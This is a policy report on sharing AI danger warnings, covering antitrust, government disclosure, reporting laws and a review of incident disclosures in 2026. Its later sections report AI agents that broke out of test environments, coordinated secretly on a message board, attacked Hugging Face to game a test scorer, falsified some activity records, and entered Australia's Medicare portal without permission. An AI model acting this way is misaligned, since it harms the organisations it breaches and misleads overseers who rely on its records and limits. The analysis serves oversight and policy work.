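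The Just Security article calls abuse "highly unlikely" under these safeguards. Its writers belong to the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill and advised its sponsors. Google has also endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. In September an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the Banks–Schiff proposal was in the bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October.

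On 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). No public report appears to show whether the exemption was still in the bill in December. Companies can't rely on the exemption unless Congress enacts it.

### European law

An American exemption would not protect companies from European Union competition law, which can apply to an agreement that affects European markets even if American companies made it in California. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect. Its examples include agreements to limit production or technical development, so a joint delay would be risky in Europe too.

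European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies usually have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets them.

A 2023 EU regulation exempts some joint research in advance. Felstead quotes its reasoning that cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. The exemption could support joint work on a better filter, but offers little help to companies that want to hold back a model.

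### Is the law the obstacle, or doubt about it?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged safety information under an agreement signed in 2025, and no regulator is publicly known to have challenged it. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year and published the results. A court could still object to some of this, but the companies' experience suggests that antitrust law leaves considerable room for ordinary safety warnings.

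Doubt about the law still seems to limit what companies discuss. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify attempts to copy their models, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Caution about countermeasures is understandable, because a joint plan to refuse service to suspected copiers could look like a boycott.

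The Just Security article adds that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. Legal review can also delay a warning until after attackers have used the flaw. Smaller companies have fewer lawyers to do this review and don't belong to the Forum.

Much of this evidence comes from people who want an exemption. A company that would rather keep a finding from its rivals can also blame antitrust law, and the Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Nobody appears to have counted how many warnings lawyers have stopped. The Forum's members could have asked the Department of Justice to review a standard warning. None had done so by the time of Felstead's paper, and this suggests that legal doubt is not the only obstacle to sharing.

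The developer's lawyers could remove much of the doubt about sharing the biological step by approving a standard form in advance. The form would have fields for the step, the test questions and any jailbreak, but not for prices, release dates or promises about how the recipient will respond. An engineer could then send a warning the same day.

However companies arranged a joint delay, it would carry antitrust risk unless they had an exemption or a law required them to pause. Such a law would also bind developers that had refused to join a voluntary agreement.

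## What should governments be told?

A government can act on a warning in ways that no company or newspaper can. It can compare a model's answers with secret intelligence about a weapons programme, or order a supplier to change how it screens customers. But officials can also leak a warning, use it in their own operations, or hold it against the company that sent it. A developer that has stopped its model from helping with a step towards a biological weapon therefore has to work out what information officials would need to act, and which officials should receive it.

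### What officials can do with a warning

O'Brien and colleagues list possible responses in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is one that can be used for harm or good, such as finding flaws in software. The table groups the main government responses and shows what each might require for the biological step.

| Government response | What officials would need to know |
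|---|---|
| Warn suppliers and possible targets | The step and the materials it requires |
| Compare the finding with classified knowledge | The step and examples of the model's answers |
| Test other models | The test questions and how the testers got the model to perform at its best |
| Compel a repair | Which models have the ability and how often their safeguards fail |
| Coordinate agencies and allies | A short description of the danger and a list of who already knows |

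A company can't judge alone how much its finding would help an attacker, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified. Its biologists may think a step is trivial when an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group has been stuck on it for years, or think it is crucial when the agency knows of an easier route. Officials may not be able to tell the company which is true, but they can still ask it to strengthen its filter.

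A government could also order tests of other models trained on a similar scale, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The tests would show how many companies have the same problem, which the first developer can't find out by itself.

Whether a government can make a developer fix a problem depends on its laws. California can fine a developer under its main AI safety law, but that law doesn't let officials order a fix or stop a release. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

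For most of these purposes, officials don't need the jailbreak that defeats the filter, and they almost never need the training method. A developer can leave both out of its first report and supply them later if an agency explains why it needs them.

A warning is also less useful if it comes late. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers don't yet know about a dangerous ability or can't reach a model that has it. Once a company releases a model, anyone can look for the ability and may need only a jailbreak to use it. The developer should therefore brief officials after it confirms the test result and before it releases the model.

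### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

A company that wants to give such a warning may not know whom to call. The health department understands pathogens and the energy department runs laboratories that study weapons, but both may lack staff who can interpret AI test results. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and proposed a system with three roles.

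"Finders" discover the capability. They may be independent researchers or work for the developer, an outside evaluator or the government. They report to a "coordinator", preferably an office in the US government, which checks how serious each report is and passes the important ones on. The "defenders" who receive them include government agencies, other AI companies, and businesses such as DNA suppliers and firms that rent out computing power.

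The coordinator would send a report to the standing group for that kind of risk. Separate groups would handle biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, manipulation, and models that escape control. Each group would have a lead agency, and all its members would receive the report at once. For the biological step, the health department might lead the group, which would check the finding and then brief suppliers. If a threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the president and the National Security Council would take over the response.

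Some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers, are not the responsibility of any existing agency. The coordinator would have to manage them until somebody better placed took them on.

One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows how the process could help defenders. Partway through training, a company finds that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which informs the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirms the result, the company tightens its security, and the two use the model to find and repair flaws in several industries. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

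This works in the story because the defenders have the same ability as the attackers and a year's head start. The biological step gives defenders less of an advantage. A model that corrects laboratory errors might help somebody develop a vaccine, but it can't fix people's vulnerability to a virus the way it can fix software.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or up to about 67 per employee. Most reports would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. Independent researchers might send many more reports of lower quality, so the office could give known experts an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

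What companies tell the office would depend partly on where in government it sits. The paper considers four candidates, including CISA, which already exchanges warnings about cyber threats with companies. Another is the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which isn't a regulator, so companies may worry less about how it will use what they disclose.

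Nobody has tested the design, and it depends on a definition that the experts found too vague. If the law said only that companies must report "dangerous" capabilities, cautious lawyers would report everything to avoid a penalty, while others would hold back reports that the law might not protect. A usable rule would have to name a test and a result, such as people with modest training completing a listed laboratory task twice as often with the model as without it.

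When the paper appeared, a 2023 executive order already required developers of the largest models to send some test results to the Commerce Department. The order relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that the government had mainly used for surveys of the defence industry. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this was a secure legal basis for permanent reporting and wanted Congress to pass a law instead. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the states began to write their own reporting rules.

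### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators rewrote through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* to resemble California's law, takes effect a year later. Illinois added its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. In Europe, the AI Act sets companies' duties, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains in detail how companies can meet them.

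| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in Illinois | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
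| **What counts as an incident** | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | The same | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious security breaches, including theft of a model |
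| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **What is public** | The safety framework, a report on each new model, and anonymous yearly totals of incidents from 2027 | The same, with totals from 2028 | The framework, model reports, and a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these are needed to assess or reduce risk |
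| **What may be redacted** | Whatever must be withheld to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | Sensitive parts of the audit report, though the auditor sees unredacted documents | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

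The three American laws all define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

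These definitions leave out events a government would probably want to know about. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, California would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt, unless another part of the definition applied. The EU code requires developers to report the theft alone within five days. California also counts an AI agent's escape only if it kills or injures someone, which helps explain why state officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold.

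The exception is deception, which the developer must report even if it hurts nobody. This applies only if the model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company without hiding anything from its developer might not qualify.

The deadlines also start at different points. In California, the developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. In New York, it has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The second condition makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying its conclusion.

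### Would the biological step have to be reported?

Nobody has got past the filter or been hurt, so the developer would not have to file an incident report in any of the three states. But when a large developer releases a new model in California, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It can redact the name of the step to protect public safety, but must describe the redaction and give a reason for it as far as that same concern allows.

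California's government learns little more than the public does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law doesn't require a similar confidential report about the models they sell. A company that redacts its public report must keep the original for five years, but doesn't have to show it to any official. So a developer could obey the law without telling anyone in government which step to defend against.

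The Illinois audit, which begins in 2028, only partly closes this gap. An independent auditor will be able to read the unredacted documents and report whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The company must then send a redacted copy of that report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The auditor may confirm that the redacted test exists, but officials still won't know the step unless they ask and the company answers.

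European officials would probably learn more. A company that follows the code must report to the EU's AI Office on each model at release, including how it assessed the risks and what it did about them. The developer would have to explain in that report that, before it added the safeguards, the model could help with biological weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

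The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million. New York's original act would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million fine is probably too small to change a large company's behaviour, although the lawsuit and publicity might.

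States can also learn about dangers from developers' employees. California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has similar protections, but Morrison Foerster notes that New York's RAISE Act has none. An engineer in New York who reported that a biological filter was switched off would have to rely on other laws for protection.

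### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Officials should hear about the biological step during a review before release, because they could then test the filter and brief suppliers before attackers had access to the model. But a company that expected an awkward result could decline to take part.

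Another arrangement, Gold Eagle, is a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems find. It resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it handles only the easiest part of the problem, because software makers can usually fix the flaws. A clearinghouse for biological capabilities would more often have to decide whom to warn about something that nobody can fix.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. It does not specify how independent reviews should work, so a signatory could comply without letting reviewers pass a dangerous finding to the government. The White House's Super Intelligence Force takes a stricter tone in demanding immediate reports, but its demand concerns models that act outside their limits. It would not cover the developer's model, which only answered the testers' questions.

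Congress may replace some of this with law. The main bill on reporting is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

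The rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so Illinois could probably keep its audits. California, New York and Illinois can each let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of every incident report, while California would not.

On 1 December 2026 the bill was still pending. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want hearings on how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reports and a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

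More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to use their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out quickly what happened. This may inform Congress faster than a formal report would. But legislators' contacts are a poor channel for a detail as sensitive as the biological step, because nobody has agreed in advance who may receive it or how they must protect it.

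### Telling other governments

A pathogen or an AI agent can cross a border, so the first government to hear of a danger may need to tell others. The United States, Britain and several other countries have AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. These institutes formed an international network in 2024. Lara Thurnherr of King's College London considered what the British and American institutes should tell the rest. Those two institutes have the most to share because leading AI companies work in their countries.

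Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the two AI safety institutes share information with the network of institutes if it contains no company secrets and if a leak could not help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. Otherwise, they should withhold it from the network for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

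| Recommendation | Thurnherr's examples | For the biological step |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, test software, definitions of an incident | How to test whether a model gives useful laboratory advice |
| Decide case by case | Results shared after a model's release, forecasts, detailed test methods | The level of risk before and after safeguards, and perhaps the test questions |
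| Keep from the network, but consider telling an ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | The name of the step, while the model is still unreleased |

The ratings are Thurnherr's own judgements, and she says future work should split the categories more finely. She judges each item by what Britain and the United States would gain or lose. A country without a large AI company might rank the same information differently, because it faces the risk of an attack but has no trade secrets to protect.

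Her rule on timing makes defence harder. Results are most sensitive before release, when they could reveal a company's plans to competitors, but that is also when a warning gives other countries the most time. Those countries need the warning because an attacker can order the material abroad if only American suppliers improve their screening. The American institute could avoid much of this problem by naming the step and the material but leaving out the company, the model and its score.

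Telling too much can cause problems besides leaks. Thurnherr notes that most companies give the institutes access voluntarily and may stop if their secrets reach a foreign competitor. If every institute copies one country's tests, they may all miss the same danger. Britain could reduce that risk by giving a partner the general question about laboratory skill, letting it write its own test, and then comparing results.

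Rival governments need a narrower arrangement. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and began attacking computers in China, the United States could promptly tell China that the attack was an accident and which addresses it was coming from. That would help Chinese engineers stop the attack and might keep their government from mistaking it for an act of war. The message would disclose little about how the model works.

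The biological step is much harder to discuss through that channel. China has an interest in stopping terrorists from getting this help, and Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download, so a warning might lead them to train the ability out of the next version. But the warning would also reveal to a competing military what an American model can do. American and Chinese officials could begin by agreeing on which kinds of laboratory help they want their developers to test for, without reporting any results. They would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, or each side could stay silent about events the other expected it to report.

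### Leaks and offensive use

Every office that receives a report can leak it. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies fear leaks of their trade secrets and damage to their reputations, and advise the coordinator to collect only what it needs to decide who should see the report. In California, only staff with a "specific need to know" may see the summaries about internal use. The state's public-records law exempts all incident reports and risk summaries sent to the state, and New York has a similar exemption.

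These rules are weaker once an official passes a report on. California's attorney general and emergency office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to public safety and trade secrets, while New York's officials "may consider" those risks but don't have to. A developer can protect itself by keeping the written report brief, since both states require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use. It could then give the dangerous details in person to the few officials who need them.

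A government may also use what it learns to attack. Spies looking for flaws to exploit can use the same ability that helps engineers find and repair them. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations. A company that reports a flaw under such a rule may therefore help that government's hackers, even as it protects its customers from other attackers.

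Governments are probably less tempted to turn a biological finding into a weapon, because nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans biological weapons. But defensive research can look much like weapons research from outside. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States offer other countries credible signs that it won't turn a reported capability into a weapon. They point to the yearly reports on biological facilities that treaty members exchange.

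A law could also limit what agencies may do with a report. The Banks–Schiff bill would require companies to use the information they exchange only for security, and Congress could put the same limit on agencies. Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation by a secret service, so the choice of recipient probably matters more than the law's wording. If a civilian testing body received the report and sent an intelligence agency only the question it needed answered, fewer people with an offensive mission would have the details. The answer would take longer, though, and might be worse.

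### Retaliation

Reports of failed safeguards also give officials material to use against a company they dislike. Suppose a developer publicly opposes the government's AI policy and then reports that its biological filter failed for a week. An official could use that failure as grounds for canceling the developer's contract while ignoring a longer failure at a friendlier company. Even if this never happened, companies that feared it would write vaguer reports.

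In Illinois, state law sends incident reports to the attorney general as well as to the emergency agency, and only the attorney general can sue under that law. The official who decides whether to punish a company therefore also receives its admission. That makes enforcement quicker, but a company will probably be less frank with a prosecutor than with a laboratory.

O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to be impartial, with funding and staff that don't depend on any one party. Congress could go further and bar agencies from using a company's voluntary report as grounds for a penalty or a contract decision, while still letting them act on evidence from other sources. An official who wanted to punish the company would then have to show where the evidence came from.

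It also helps if more than one office holds the report. Under New York's rule, a company that chose to follow an equivalent federal standard would send its incident reports to state and federal officials at the same time. If a federal official exaggerated one company's failure or hid another's, state officials could compare the two reports. But the second copy could leak, so sharing with both offices is better for a description of what went wrong than for the name of the step.

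### Companies that stop looking

A duty to report what a company finds may discourage it from searching. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful test for dangerous biological abilities costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding one, and that finding it early spares the company $15 million in later losses. With no duty to report, the test is worth running, because it gains the company an average of $1 million (0.2 × $15 million − $2 million). If the company had to report a discovery and doing so cost it more than $5 million, the test would lose money on average.

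Now suppose that a law requires the company to report any such ability, and that reporting costs it $8 million in delay, legal fees and bad publicity. The test is then worth 0.2 × (15 − 8) − 2 = −$0.6 million, so a company that cared only about money would not run it. Fining companies that hide their findings wouldn't change this, because a company that never tested has no findings to hide. California's maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't even persuade such a company to report an ability it had already found, because reporting would cost eight times as much as the fine.

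Two changes could alter this result. If confidentiality and legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $3 million, the test is worth 0.2 × (15 − 3) − 2 = $0.4 million, and the company runs it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend protection modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, so that a company doesn't risk liability by reporting its results. They also found that testers may fear prosecution. For example, a researcher who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving the answer.

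The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. If a company could escape all liability for a disabled filter by mentioning it to an agency, it would have less reason to keep the filter running. California's law makes the reports confidential but doesn't shield a company from a lawsuit over the incident itself.

The other way is to require the test. California, New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own published safety framework. If a company had promised the biological test in its framework, and the state was certain to notice if it skipped the test, the company would run it, because skipping it would cost $1 million and running it would cost an expected $0.6 million. But each company writes its own framework, and a company that expected an unwelcome result could promise a weaker test or describe the test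 so loosely that almost anything would comply.

Officials could check for this by running tests themselves. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to pay for government testers so that agencies don't depend entirely on what companies say. If government testers found the biological step in a model whose developer had reported nothing, they could ask what test the company had run and compare that test with its rivals' tests. A company that expected this would have more reason to test for the step before the government did.

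## How did companies disclose their incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Companies can usually report such incidents usefully without helping attackers, so these cases show how they behave when the main risk of disclosure is to their own reputation.

The table gives the dates for five cases. Some Hugging Face users had left their tokens, the codes that give software access to their accounts, exposed online.

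| Case | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three companies | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI: exposed Hugging Face tokens | 13 and 26 May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | 24 September |
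| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July from Hugging Face; unknown from OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

A company that announces an incident three months late may have failed to notice it earlier, or may have noticed and kept quiet. Better monitoring helps companies discover incidents sooner, while a reporting rule mainly shortens the delay between discovery and disclosure.

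### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers, told the public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company reported that a system of AI agents had entered part of its infrastructure over a weekend, taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face had closed the entry points and told law enforcement, but did not know which model the agents used.

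The disclosure also showed AI developers that their safeguards can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead, and said it was passing its experience on to the commercial models' developers. They might not have learned of the problem if the victim had not been willing to describe it.

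On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, according to the company's technical report of 26 August.

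Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected the parts by exchanging details privately. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link the same day and published a statement on 21 July.

In that statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't mean public reporting has failed, if the company dates its corrections. This is a good defence of publishing early, but it doesn't justify leaving out facts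 that a company's staff already knew.

The July statement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the earlier warnings, which OpenAI described in its August report:

- **26 May:** Around this date, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
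- **5 July:** After another alert, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI shut that copy down and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The monitoring tools had worked at least twice. But OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although responders had seen it in June.

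OpenAI was much quicker to report an ordinary software flaw. On 6 July, one day after finding the damage, it told JFrog, the maker of the compromised service, about the vulnerability. Security teams have an established routine for such reports, but OpenAI seems to have had none for a warning that agents were working together to get around their limits.

### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day as a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had already revealed the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a much better estimate of its scale, finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and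 files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that its models did it to obtain the test's answers. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

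This difference matters to other developers. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, a company could reduce the danger by keeping the answers off the internet. If they were trying to fool the scorer, the company would also need to remove impossible tasks and stop agents from communicating. METR and Redwood found that the agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI had not used such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

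The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they examined. They saw no large deception but couldn't rule it out. Companies reconstruct incidents largely from these records, so a developer that reports what its agents did should also explain how it checked that the records were genuine.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records METR and Redwood read dated from 7 July or later. The two groups did not examine the company's response or confirm the claims in its report, which they hadn't seen before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the earlier warnings. The account is believable because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other warnings.

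Scrutiny improved the evidence within those limits. After METR and Redwood pointed out that the data they had was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. The two groups then had about 1,300 agent records, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of discovering its agents' role, but it took at least four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. On 18 June, American time, an agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

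Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

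Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon. Its staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

| Interval | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the event to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | At most 54 days |
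| From discovery to notice to the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From notice to OpenAI's or the government's announcement | 1 day | 14 days |

OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after its model broke into the Medicare portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives the usual figure of 84 days, which counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach, and then at least 29 more to tell anyone outside the company.

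The flaw was still present when Services Australia tested the portal in September, so another attacker could have found and used it during the 29 days when OpenAI was preparing its message. OpenAI and the government both said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but OpenAI could not know who else might try.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called OpenAI's response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

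OpenAI could have sent Services Australia two messages, one in August saying that an agent might have entered the portal and another once it knew more. Waiting for more facts can spare a victim a false alarm, but Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face, by contrast, had noticed its attackers by itself.

OpenAI also told the agency more than it first told the public. Albanese said on 24 September that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. The company's email, however, had said the agent created a small test file there. Publishing that fact would not have given attackers a method, so security is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

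The Medicare portal was one of at least five Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents had accessed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) also refers to a notice about a sixth. Worldwide, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving agents that acted against their users' intentions. The cases with public dates are therefore a small sample, which probably includes the most serious or newsworthy ones.

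The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review old records, which is how it found the Medicare breach. By October it was searching agent activity back to November 2025, using its own models to read about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A smaller developer might be unable to afford such a search, and could then honestly report that it knew of no incidents.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

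On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner for leaving the test environment connected to the internet. The breaches dated back to April. How much blame Anthropic deserves for the delay in disclosing them depends on when it discovered them.

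Meta made a statement in August. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May, but only after a press report. Such a confirmation is weaker evidence of openness than a voluntary announcement, because the company can no longer keep the incident quiet. OpenAI's July admission also came after its victim, Hugging Face, had gone public, although Hugging Face had not named OpenAI.

Anthropic's later disclosures show why the scope of a company's search matters. At the October hearing, Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications with the US State Department. Both statements can be true, but someone who heard only the first might have thought that Anthropic's models had not used any government's systems. A clearer statement would give the period,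 countries and kinds of activity it had searched.

### Could an earlier warning have prevented the later cases?

Anthropic's breaches began before the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, so an early warning from Anthropic could in principle have helped OpenAI. But it would not have repaired the flaws in OpenAI's systems, because the immediate causes were different. Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, while OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

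On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue. They might have stopped it if they had known that Anthropic's models had already attacked real companies during tests, but Anthropic would have had to discover its own breaches by then.

A testing firm that works for several developers, such as Irregular, could also warn them of problems. If it finds a faulty internet connection at one client, it can ask the others to check theirs without naming the first, though it may need permission in its contracts. According to Dubach, OpenAI said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

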